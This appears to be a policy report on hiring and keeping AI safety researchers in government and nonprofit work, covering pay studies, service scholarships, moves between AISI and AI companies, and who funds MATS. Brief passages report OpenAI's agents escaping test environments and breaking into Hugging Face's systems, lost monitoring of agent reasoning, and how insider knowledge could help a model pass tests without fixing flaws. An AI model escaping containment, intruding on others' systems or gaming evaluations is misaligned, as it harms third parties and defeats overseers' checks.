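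## What has kept people in lower-paid public work in other fields?

Economists studying other professions have used a lottery for student aid and a public job advertised at two salaries to make comparisons that AI safety programmes have not made. The results are good evidence about who accepts a lower-paid public job but much weaker evidence about who stays, because most of the studies ended soon after people chose a job. The pay gaps were also far smaller than the one facing a researcher with an offer from OpenAI.

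### What scientists will give up in order to publish

Many scientists like to publish, but a company may want to keep its results secret. If scientists value publishing, a job that allows it should pay less than an equally good job that forbids it. This discount is hard to measure because the best scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. For example, an average biologist might be able to earn $60,000 in a job that allows publishing or $75,000 in one that doesn't, while an outstanding biologist could earn $80,000 or $100,000. Each would give up a fifth of the higher salary to publish. But anyone who compared the average biologist's $75,000 job, which forbids publishing, with the outstanding biologist's $80,000 job, which allows it, would conclude that freedom comes with higher pay.

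In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same postdoctoral biologist. The jobs that let a biologist do more science paid less than that biologist's other offers. This was still true when Stern left out universities, so low academic salaries can't explain it. The pay discount usually quoted from the study is about 20%, the figure Sanders and Schneier cite.

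Even with an average discount of 20%, some scientists may not accept a pay cut that large. *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work. Some would hardly give up publishing for any amount of extra pay, but over a third of those most likely to seek research jobs in industry would give it up for no extra pay.

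The same two researchers explain their method in *The Price of Silence*, an earlier paper on 1,400 junior life scientists. They asked each scientist to name the lowest salary he or she would accept from companies that differed only in how much they let staff publish. The difference between the answers is how much salary that scientist would give up to be able to publish more. A few respondents seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

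In the larger survey, candidates who thought highly of their own ability, or who had trained at leading universities, put a higher price on being able to publish. They also expected higher pay than other candidates did, even from a company that let them publish.

These were answers to hypothetical questions, and people may ask for more in a survey than they would accept in a negotiation. Stern studied real job offers, but only in biology, and biologists with several offers are probably more employable than their colleagues. Neither study tracked how long people stayed in their jobs.

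The reason someone wants to publish could affect how long they stay. Sauermann and Roach suggest that an employer can pay scientists less if they value open research for its own sake. A scientist who publishes mainly to impress future employers may demand higher pay later, or leave. The young authors who moved to large technology firms after getting a paper into ICLR may have published for that reason.

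This discount would help a public-interest employer recruit AI researchers only if the employer offered more freedom than the company it is competing with. Universities usually do, but AISI keeps a lot of its research private. The discount would also have to be large enough for the employer to afford the researchers. If OpenAI's UK staff would accept 20% less than their average salary of £794,000 in return for freedom to publish, a public employer would still have to pay them about £635,000.

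Other attractions can also make up for low pay. *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2024) found that science and engineering PhDs whose first jobs were at start-ups earned about 17% less. The gap was widest for the most able people, and it persisted over their early careers. Start-ups could still hire talented staff because many people wanted to work for one, which gave them a large pool of applicants.

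Well-known AI safety nonprofits are in a similar position, since some of their programmes attract thousands of applicants. But people who join start-ups may hope their shares will eventually make up for a low salary, and a government can't offer them shares.

### Does better pay attract less committed people?

Low pay may help a public employer by discouraging applicants who care mainly about money. If so, doubling salaries at AISI might attract researchers who are less committed. Experiments in Mexico, Uganda and Zambia have tested versions of this idea, and their results seem to conflict.

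In 2011 the Mexican government set out to recruit 350 community development agents for some of the country's poorest and most violent areas. The agents would identify problems with public services and work with local authorities to fix them. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, used the recruitment drive to test the effect of pay. According to a summary by the research network J-PAL, *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*, the researchers randomly chose 65 of 106 recruitment sites to advertise the job at 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500. The other 41 advertised it at 3,750 pesos. All 2,254 applicants took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and interest in public service.

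The higher salary attracted more capable applicants. Applicants at high-salary sites had earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the IQ test. A typical applicant at these sites outscored about 58% of applicants at low-salary sites (50% would mean no difference). They were also slightly more committed to public service, scoring 0.09 standard deviations higher on that measure, so a typical high-salary applicant outscored about 54% of the low-salary group.

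Higher pay also made people more likely to accept a job offer, with about 43% accepting at the lower salary and 58% at the higher one. The higher salary made the most difference for unattractive posts. At the lower salary, every additional 10 kilometres from home reduced acceptance by 2.7 percentage points, and moving a job from the most developed municipality to the least developed reduced it by 50 points. At the higher salary, neither distance nor the municipality's level of development had any noticeable effect.

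The study's measure of commitment may be unreliable. Applicants answered questions about compassion and civic duty as part of an exam for a job they wanted, and those competing for the better-paid version had more reason to exaggerate. The study also didn't examine how well people worked after they started.

In Uganda, the prospect of higher earnings put off committed people. Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, studied how BRAC, a large development nonprofit, recruited women as community health promoters. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, one experiment tested how information about earnings changed 6,845 women's view of the job, and another tested how it changed who applied among 4,863 potential applicants.

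*Financial Incentives as Signals* reports that advertising higher earnings attracted 36% more applicants and made BRAC more likely to fill each vacancy. But women who expected the job to be lucrative also thought it would do less good for the community. Advertising higher earnings also made the women who most wanted to help others less likely to apply. When these women did take the job, they stayed longer and performed better than other recruits.

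*Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf et al., 2020) describes an experiment in Zambia in which some advertisements for a new government health job emphasised promotion within the civil service, while others emphasised service to the community. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, an earlier paper on the experiment, found that recruits attracted by a career had more skills and ambition than those attracted by "doing good". The career-attracted recruits also provided more services, changed people's health practices and produced better health outcomes, based on data from a mobile platform, official records and household surveys.

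Ashraf et al. found in the later paper that the career advertisements attracted applicants who were less public-spirited on average, but only among the less able applicants. The most able applicants were equally public-spirited whichever advertisement they answered, and the government hired mostly from this group. Child malnutrition fell by about 25% as a result.

#### Why the results differ

Part of the explanation is how much applicants knew about the work. The health promoter's job in Uganda was new, so women had to guess what it involved, and high earnings may have made it sound more like a business than a service. The Mexican programme was also new, but most people are familiar with salaried government posts. Applicants there probably inferred little from an extra 1,250 pesos a month about whether the job was worthwhile.

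The results also depend on how employers choose among applicants. Suppose a job attracts 100 applicants at low pay, 60 of them strongly committed, and 140 at higher pay, 70 of them strongly committed. The higher pay lowers the committed share from 60% to 50%, but an employer who can recognise commitment has ten more strongly committed people to choose from. Zambia's government benefited in a similar way by picking the ablest people from a pool that was less public-spirited overall. In Uganda, some of the most committed women never applied, so the employer couldn't have selected them.

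Deserranno also observed how long recruits stayed and how well they worked, while Dal Bó and colleagues had only exam answers and job acceptances. Higher pay might have had the same drawback in Mexico without showing up in their results. But Deserranno varied what women expected to earn, and some recruits may have left because the job paid less than they had hoped. That would be a reason to write honest advertisements, but it wouldn't show that low pay improves retention.

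AISI's position is closer to the Mexican government's than to BRAC's. Researchers can easily find out what AISI does, and they know that AI companies pay far more. An AISI salary of £200,000 would still look like a sacrifice to someone with a company offer, so it is unlikely to suggest that the work does little good. A little-known new institute should be more careful about offering high salaries, especially if applicants can't tell whether it serves the public or its corporate donors.

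The Zambian experiment suggests that offering ambitious people a career is a cheaper way to recruit them. A public institute with several grades could promise more advancement than a small nonprofit can. But the promotions would have to exist, and the institute would have to be good at recognising ability. MATS has difficulty predicting which applicants its mentors will rate highly, which is some reason to doubt that the institute could do this well.

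### Student debt and loan repayment

Some graduates would like a public-interest job but feel they owe too much money to take one. Field (2009), in *Educational Debt Burden and Career Choice*, tested this using a lottery at New York University's law school that assigned students to one of two aid packages of equal value. In one, students took out loans, which the school paid off if they worked in public interest law. In the other, the school covered tuition from the start, and students had to reimburse it if they did other work.

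Under both packages, a graduate who went into public interest law therefore paid nothing, and one who joined a corporate firm had to pay. The main difference was that students with the first package were in debt while they studied and looked for jobs.

Students with the tuition package were 36% to 45% more likely than students with loans to take a first job in public interest law. These are relative increases, so if 20 of every 100 students with loans took such a job, 27 to 29 of every 100 with the tuition package would. The comparison uses only classes in which the lottery did not affect who enrolled, according to an earlier version of the paper, Field (2006). In classes that learned the lottery result before enrolling, those offered the tuition package were nearly twice as likely to enroll, so the two groups of students might have differed before law school began.

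The packages were worth the same, so a purely financial calculation can't easily explain the result. Field attributes it to debt aversion, a dislike of owing money even when someone else is likely to repay it.

*Constrained After College*, by Rothstein and Rouse, found a similar pattern at a highly selective university that replaced students' loans with grants in the early 2000s. Debt led graduates to choose much better-paid jobs and made them less likely to take low-paid public-interest ones. Unlike Field's law students, the students who received grants were also better off financially, so dislike of debt may not be the only cause. The university also didn't hold a lottery, so the researchers had to assume that nothing else changed students' choices at the same time.

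Loan repayment will probably do less to keep people in AI safety work than in law. US federal agencies have long been able to repay up to $60,000 of an employee's student loans in return for at least three years' service. That could help a law graduate who wants to work on AI policy. But doctoral students in computing usually receive free tuition and a stipend, so many technical researchers finish with little debt. The $60,000 is also small compared with what a company can offer them.

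Field's result is more useful to funders designing scholarships. It suggests that a funder who wants students to enter public service should pay for their education at the start and ask for the money back if they go elsewhere, instead of lending them money and promising to cancel the debt. Field measured only the first job, so her study doesn't show that those students will stay in public service.

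### Scholarships that require government service

The CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service programme pays for students' cybersecurity degrees and gives them a stipend. In return, they must work in government cybersecurity after graduating. According to the trade publication MeriTalk, the programme awarded $621 million to about 4,700 people from 2000 to 2022, which comes to about $132,000 each.

The final rule from the National Science Foundation, which runs the programme, allows recipients to work for federal agencies, Congress, state, local and tribal governments, and certain nonprofits involved in critical infrastructure (NSF, 2023). Recipients can also teach cybersecurity at a participating university. They have to start work within 18 months of finishing the scholarship and normally complete their service within five years, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile.

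People who break the agreement have to repay the scholarship, either directly or as a federal student loan. If they have served at least a year, the amount they owe falls in proportion to the time served, according to the legislation reproduced in PocketLaw's *Federal Cyber Scholarship-for-Service Program*. Someone who received $132,000, owed three years' service and left after one would have to repay $88,000.

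That is a heavy debt for most people in their twenties, but a researcher at a leading AI company could earn $88,000 in about a month, counting equity. The company could also pay off the debt to recruit her. The penalty would have to be much larger to keep her in government, and Field's study suggests that a larger penalty would discourage many students from accepting the scholarship.

#### How many stay after the obligation ends?

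There is no firm answer for CyberCorps because only 32% to 50% of recipients reply to the federal personnel office's surveys. *Cybersecurity Workforce*, a review by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that this is too few for reliable and complete results. If 32% of recipients replied and all of them still worked for the government, the true share of recipients still in government could be anywhere from 32% to 100%. GAO also criticised the National Science Foundation for having no strategy to identify and manage the programme's risks.

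NSF's *CyberCorps® Scholarship for Service (SFS) 2023 Biennial Report* (2023) covers how long graduates stay in their first positions. This differs from how long they stay in government, because someone who moves to a better post at another agency has left her first position without leaving public service. An AI safety scheme with a service obligation should record each person's employer one, three and five years after the obligation ends. The one-year record would show whether people leave as soon as they can.

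Some obstacles come from the government itself. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, gathered recommendations from the academics who run CyberCorps at their universities. To help the government recruit and keep graduates, they wanted officials to address long waits for security clearance and other uncertainties in federal hiring. They also wanted the programme to take more doctoral students and to consider measures of success other than placing every recipient in the federal government.

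A service obligation also requires the government to have jobs available. Each January, hundreds of CyberCorps students attend a compulsory careers fair in Washington to meet dozens of agencies. Route Fifty's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* (2025) reports that disruption to federal hiring left many recruits in debt. The NSF rule lets recipients apply to postpone or cancel their obligations, but a student willing to serve shouldn't have to depend on an official's discretion. A similar scholarship for AI safety should cancel the debt automatically if the student can't find a qualifying post within a set time.

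The US armed forces face a similar problem with staff they have already hired. The Defense Department spends hundreds of thousands of dollars training personnel in advanced cyber skills, according to Nextgov's *Military Branches Losing Expensive Cyber Talent to the Private Sector, Watchdog Says* (2022). The Navy and Air Force require three years of active duty after long and expensive courses, but not all services do. GAO reviewed these rules because the department faces growing competition from private employers for people with these skills.

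A government AI institute could use a similar agreement to keep people for a third year when they would otherwise leave after two. Researchers with company offers would have no reason to sign unless the institute offered something valuable in return, such as training or a paid doctorate. A bonus for completing the third year would do the same without putting anyone in debt.

### Taking a public job and staying in it

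Of the studies in the table, only Deserranno's provides direct evidence about who stays in a public-service job. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Study | What differed | Difference in pay | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | Freedom to do science | About 20% | Job offers |
| Sauermann and Roach | Freedom to publish | None for over a third of likely industry researchers | Survey answers |
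| *Can Technology Startups Hire Talented Early Employees?* | Start-up or other employer | About 17% | First jobs and early-career pay |
| Dal Bó and colleagues | Advertised salary | 33% | Applications and acceptances |
| Deserranno | Advertised earnings | — | Applications, performance and length of stay |
| Ashraf et al. | Advertised career prospects | None | Applications, performance and health outcomes |
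| Field | Timing of debt | None, as the packages had equal value | Enrolment and first job |
| *Constrained After College* | Loans or grants | — | Early-career jobs |

People weigh different things when they take a job and when they decide whether to stay. An applicant compares the advertised job with her other offers. Two years later, she knows what the work is like, has more skills and may have much better offers. A tuition grant that helped her take the job no longer gives her a reason to stay. Freedom to publish may still attract her, but her publications also make it easier for her to leave.

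Deserranno's evidence suggests that retention depends partly on whom an employer recruits. If the most committed recruits stay longest, an AI institute could improve retention by identifying them at the interview. Improving retention this way would be harder in AI safety than in a Ugandan village, because a committed researcher might decide that she can help most on a company's safety team and leave public-interest work. Linos and colleagues' long-term comparison of policy fellows with finalists is closer to the evidence needed in AI safety than any of the recruitment experiments.

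The studies that measured pay differences found or tested gaps of a third or less. Law is probably a closer match to AI, since large corporate firms pay new graduates several times as much as most legal charities do, but Field didn't test the effect of changing that gap. OpenAI's average UK salary is more than five times AISI's £145,000, even without shares. Akcigit and colleagues found that the best-paid 1% of AI scientists who publish while working in industry earn $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap five times as large as in 2001.

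The Mexican experiment shows why these results are hard to apply to such people. Applicants had earned an average of 4,276 pesos a month in their last jobs, so the lower salary offered was 12% below that and the higher one was 17% above it. The equivalent experiment for OpenAI's UK staff would compare public salaries of about £700,000 and £930,000. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that raising pay by 1% would increase the supply of workers by around 2%. There is no reason to expect the same response when AISI raises a salary from £145,000 to £160,000 and OpenAI's offer is still several times higher.

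The results should apply better to people without such offers, who make up most of the field's applicants. AI researchers who moved from universities to industry earned an average of 63% more, which is only about twice the gap between Mexico's two salaries. Many new graduates face no gap, because AISI would pay them more than an ordinary technology job. For them, a modest rise in pay, a shorter wait for security clearance or a clear route to promotion could well determine whether they take a public job.

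## Is a move to an AI company a loss to the public interest?

A researcher who leaves a government institute for an AI company may still do useful safety work there, and some later come back. The public loses most when nobody can fill the post she left, or when her new employer won't let her tell outsiders what she finds. Nobody has measured how many safety researchers move in each direction, but Anthropic says it has hired more than 35% of its past fellows.

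### The case for working inside

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder now called Coefficient Giving and later joined Anthropic, made the case for safety work at AI companies in a 2025 interview. He thinks a leading company can develop cheap safety measures that its rivals might copy, try out policies that regulators could later make compulsory, and collect data on what advanced AI can do. He also argues that Anthropic would achieve little by slowing down alone, because less cautious rivals would welcome a better chance of winning and find it easier to recruit.

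Karnofsky has a personal interest in Anthropic's success because he is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, as Fortune (2025) reported when the company hired him. But some examples support his view. Anthropic credits one of its fellows with a method that blocks whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) after only a handful of attacks. The method became a key part of the protections on Anthropic's more dangerous models. An outsider could have published it, but only Anthropic could build it into its own products.

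Companies also sometimes hold a model back, whereas AISI has no power to stop a release. OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra in autumn 2026, citing safety concerns, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. It isn't clear how much OpenAI's safety staff influenced the decision, which came just after the company had spent months explaining why its AI agents repeatedly escaped from their test environments.

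Some people leave AI companies for public-interest work. Geoffrey Irving left DeepMind for AISI, and Beth Barnes founded METR after working at OpenAI. But Akcigit and colleagues tracked academics who moved to industry and found that about 70% stayed there over the next five years. If safety researchers behave similarly, most of those who move to AI companies will not return soon.

### Irving's case for leaving

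Irving thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should quit and join governments. In an interview recorded in June 2026, he told 80,000 Hours that, "on the margin", they are wrong to stay. He means that one more person adds less to a company team with plenty of similar people than to a government or nonprofit with few. But he said that a mass departure to government would probably be bad.

He expects researchers to resist this because each has a project that nobody else is pursuing. He suggests they instead think of themselves as people with broad knowledge of AI safety who could advise a government on many questions. The company would probably pick up some of the work they left behind.

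A government job also brings a researcher closer to national security agencies and policymakers. Irving says governments sometimes listen only to other governments. When AISI presented its findings together with those of METR or Apollo Research, foreign officials listened more closely than they would have to the nonprofits alone.

Rough headcounts of safety staff aren't enough to tell whether company teams are crowded, because that also depends on how much useful work there is. A company that releases several models a year may have plenty of useful work.

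The difficulty of filling senior posts is better evidence for Irving's view. He says AISI finds it much easier to hire strong junior people than senior researchers. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) says research managers are scarce throughout the field because the job requires knowing the research, managing people and getting on with them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the published evidence on hiring, also describes senior people as scarce, but warns that many of the available sources are outdated or unreliable.

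AI companies also want senior people. Farquhar and Shah (2026), in *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, advertised several jobs across the work of Google DeepMind's safety team and said they weren't looking for any one type of person. Someone who would be one of many capable people on that team might be the only person at a small institute able to lead a whole area of research.

Irving has an interest of his own, because he co-founded Resolution, an alignment research organisation that will recruit from the same small group. Still, his plans for Resolution suggest that leaving a company would add most in mathematical theory. Resolution will do a lot of it, and he says the companies hardly touch it. A researcher who needs to experiment on a leading model during training has less reason to leave.

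### What outsiders lose

When an evaluator moves from AISI to OpenAI, AISI loses someone who could check OpenAI's claims. OpenAI gets her advice but can overrule it. She may learn far more about OpenAI's models than she could at AISI, but she needs permission to share what she learns.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how much depends on that permission. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let METR's staff and a contractor from Redwood Research work in its offices for six days to study the agents' behaviour. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, helped them investigate as their main technical contact. OpenAI then fired Korbak and two colleagues who worked on alignment, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

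Korbak says OpenAI told him he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three researchers said in a joint letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

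OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and said its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denied that the firings were related to raising safety concerns. In the full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI doesn't say what information was involved.

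Outsiders can't tell who is right, but on either account OpenAI decides what its safety staff may tell METR, and people who saw three colleagues lose their jobs will probably be more careful. OpenAI also says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors who will work inside the company. If those assessors can publish without the company's approval, the public will depend less on what employees are allowed to say.

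Confidentiality doesn't entirely prevent staff from criticising their employers. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Such frankness may be unusual. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says current employees speak publicly about these risks less than former ones do. He attributes this mainly to workplace culture, and sometimes to a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. Hubinger was also giving his opinion, which is different from releasing the test results behind one of Anthropic's safety claims.

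#### Does safety research speed up the race?

Some safety research makes AI products better and so helps companies sell them. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Irving recalls that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Alec Radford tried it on language models at OpenAI around 2017 and couldn't get it to work. OpenAI later used the method to train ChatGPT, making the model more likely to do what users asked. This improved its safety and contributed a great deal to its sales.

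The Anthropic fellow's jailbreak defence may have had a similar double effect, since better safeguards let a company sell a model it might otherwise have held back. Whether that harms the public depends largely on what rivals would do while the company waited. If they would release an equally powerful model with weaker protections, as Karnofsky fears, the public is better off with Anthropic's model on the market. Irving thinks AI development should have slowed down some time ago, and that an agreement among fewer than ten people could slow it. If such an agreement is possible, work that helps one company move faster looks much worse.

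### Company fellowships as recruitment

Anthropic's fellowship is partly a way to recruit. Anthropic asks in its job advertisement for people interested in working there full-time. Four months of paid research lets the company see how someone works before offering them a permanent job, which is what many employers told MATS they wanted.

More than 35% of fellows from past cohorts have joined Anthropic to work full-time on AI safety. If that rate held for the roughly 200 people who have taken part since early 2025, Anthropic would have hired about 70 of them. The real number is probably lower, because the 200 may include people who haven't finished.

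Second-hand reports often put the share of Anthropic fellows who later join the company above 40%. That figure seems to come from the first cohort, for which Anthropic planned only 10 to 15 places, so it would mean four to six people. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a figure for its fellowship, which opened to applicants in 2026.

Anthropic gives much less detail about the fellows it didn't hire. It says it has "supported many more fellows" to work full-time on safety at other organisations, but it doesn't give a number or name the employers, which could include AISI, rival companies or start-ups. Some of the fellows it didn't hire may have no job in the field.

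Without that breakdown, nobody can say whether the programme leaves public-interest employers with more people or fewer. Suppose Anthropic hired 70 of 200 fellows, and 20 of those 70 would otherwise have worked for a government or nonprofit. Public-interest employers would still gain ten people overall if the training led 30 of the other 130 fellows into public-interest jobs they wouldn't have got without it, but they would lose ten if it led only ten fellows into such jobs.

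### Who has left the companies

The table lists ten people who left AI companies between late 2025 and October 2026. Dashes mark missing information.

| Person | Company and work | Departure | Stated reason | Next employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI, safety research | By January 2026 | — | Anthropic |
| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, research | February | Plans for advertising in ChatGPT | — |
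| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, head of safeguards research | February | Nothing specific | — |
| Johannes Heidecke | OpenAI, head of safety | July | — | — |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, pretraining | September | Companies racing to superintelligence | Left the industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, safety systems | September | Dangerous optimism at OpenAI | — |
| Robert O'Callahan | Google DeepMind, chips | Autumn | AI progressing too fast | — |
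| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | OpenAI, safety and alignment | October | Fired | — |

Vallone moved from one AI company, OpenAI, to another, Anthropic. She now reports to Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, complaining that new products were taking priority over safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Stan's *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (2026) reports that Heidecke's departure coincided with a reorganisation that merged safety with research under a new vice-president. The merger might bring safety staff closer to the people building the models, or leave them less able to object.

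The stated reasons for leaving vary widely. Hitzig warned that advertising would tempt OpenAI to exploit what people confide to ChatGPT, according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he didn't say exactly why he was leaving. Robinson criticised OpenAI in an article for The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

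Coxon's resignation got by far the most attention. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, rather than on a safety team. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he could say he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* adds that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He was worried about what it would do as the pressure grew. In the original *Scoop* interview, he told Mills (2026), "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

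O'Callahan wasn't on a safety team either. The other eight would be about 2% of the 373 safety staff Glass.ai counted at four companies. Real turnover is almost certainly much higher, since quiet departures don't make the news. A dramatic resignation doesn't necessarily lead to a public-interest job, and the only new employer named in the table is another AI company.

To measure the flow, someone would have to count everyone who joined or left each company's safety team in a year and record where they came from or went. Public profiles would give a rough answer. For now, opposing sides of the argument can cite Irving or Anthropic's 35%, but neither is much evidence about the typical researcher.

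### Conflicts of interest in both directions

Ian Hogarth, who started in June 2023 as chair of the taskforce that later became AISI, held shares in four companies within its remit: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he gave up his holdings in the first three and in Faculty, which was outside the remit. He also arranged not to profit personally from his shares in Stability AI.

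He sold the shares at their value when he became chair, regardless of their value on the day of sale, so he couldn't profit from anything that happened after he took office, including his own actions. He also agreed not to pass on confidential information and to stay out of purchasing decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. He remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but promised to take no part in its decisions about companies AISI might test.

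AISI could use a similar arrangement for recruits from Anthropic who aren't yet allowed to sell all their shares. A recruit could agree to give away any rise in their value after the day she joined. She would still lose money if a bad test result lowered the price, so someone else would also have to cover any losses. This would be complicated, but otherwise AISI would have to turn away some of the people who know Anthropic's models best.

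Matt Clifford, who had helped set up the taskforce that became AISI, joined Anthropic in September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science and pays to use Anthropic's technology. A government department had approved the arrangement on condition that he step back from any matter where a conflict of interest could arise.

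Under pressure from MPs, Matt Clifford announced his resignation as chair of ARIA five days after starting at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. Nobody has accused him of acting improperly. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the parliamentary committee on science, welcomed the resignation but still wanted to see how officials had assessed the conflict of interest.

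Someone who leaves government can't give up what they know the way Hogarth could give up his shares. When former Prime Minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic, officials noted that he had had no access to government information for 14 months. They knew of nothing that would give the company an unfair advantage, but admitted it was hard to show that everything he had learned was out of date, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. Sunak confirmed that he wouldn't advise on specific UK policies.

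An AISI researcher who joins a company takes with them a more technical kind of knowledge, including how AISI tests models and what those tests tend to miss. The company could use it to fix flaws in its models, or to do better in the tests without fixing those flaws. A waiting period helps because it gives AISI time to change its tests.

### When a move costs the public most

Suppose an AI company wants to hire a senior researcher who leads AISI's work on one kind of risk. The company would otherwise hire someone who could do 90% as much, while AISI would leave her post empty for a year. If she moves, the company gains a tenth of her work that year and AISI loses all of it. Her work at the company would have to be about ten times as valuable as her work at AISI to make up for the loss.

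A junior colleague could be in a very different position. If AISI could quickly replace him with someone 90% as good, it would lose about as much as the company gained, and he would do more good at the company if the work there were even slightly more useful. These numbers are invented, but the difference is realistic in a field with many junior applicants and few people who can supervise them.

A company job can be worth ten times as much to the public as a public-interest job if it gives someone real influence over a model that hundreds of millions of people use. A researcher who can delay a release, or whose safeguards the company has to adopt, might have that much influence. Someone who makes models cheaper to train probably won't, even if their job title includes "safety". The right to object also matters, and a reorganisation can remove it.

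How much the public loses when a researcher leaves AISI for an AI company depends partly on how open the company is. If she can publish unfavourable results and talk to METR without asking permission each time, outsiders will still benefit from much of what she learns. Otherwise, AISI will have only what the company chooses to disclose. She should ask about this before she accepts the job, and get the answer in writing.

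## Who pays for these schemes, and how secure is the money?

By one rough count, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave more than 70% of philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2025. Together with its main donors' foundation, it supplied about 96% of the cash donated to MATS that year. Its giving is growing quickly, so a general shortage of money looks unlikely soon. But MATS could hardly stay at its current size if Coefficient Giving withdrew its support.

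### The main funders

Most of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

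The table gives estimates from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for people seeking grants.

| Funder | Background | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna's money | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises wealthy donors | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Owns a large stake in OpenAI | None | $250 million |
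| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also invests for profit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn's money | $35 million | $30 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's money | $10 million | $20 million |

Many of these figures are guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to one another. The 2025 estimate for Coefficient is higher than the total Coefficient itself reports, probably because the estimate covers a wider range of grants. Coefficient's share, counting the smaller funders in the bulletin, would fall from over 70% in 2025 to a little over half in 2026. Funding would then depend less on one funder, but much of the change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth depends on the value of an AI company.

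The Long-Term Future Fund matters more to individual careers than its size suggests. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects, and has paid for some MATS alumni to continue as independent researchers. According to the bulletin, its giving is about $3 million, less than in the past, and applicants may face delays while the fund is in transition.

AI companies mostly pay for their own fellowships, but they also give nonprofits free use of their models. MATS values the access it got from OpenAI in 2026 at $120,000 and from Google in 2025 at $100,000. Both amounts are small compared with the cash donations it receives.

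### One donor's share of MATS

MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists the donations MATS has received since it became an independent charity. Cash donations in 2025 totaled about $20.9 million. Coefficient gave $15.5 million of that, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave $4.6 million. The next largest donor gave $450,000.

In 2024 the total was much smaller, $6.2 million, and Coefficient provided about 65% of it. Another $1.5 million came from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which had managed MATS's finances before MATS became independent. Some of that $1.5 million may originally have come from Coefficient, in which case Coefficient's share was higher than 65%.

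According to Siviq, a website that republishes data from charities' tax filings, MATS finished 2024 with net assets of about $3.4 million. That was more than it spent that year, but equal to only two months of its 2025 donations. Unless MATS has since built up much larger reserves, it would have to shrink quickly if Coefficient stopped giving.

Small donors can add places to a cohort but can't replace the main funder. According to MATS, they paid for 8.5 more places in winter 2023–24, at about $22,400 each, through Manifund, a website for public grantmaking. MATS told these donors that money from several sources let it support a wider range of research.

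Anthropic and OpenAI are each the only funder of their own fellowship and can end it whenever they like. Horizon, a policy fellowship, started with money from Open Philanthropy.

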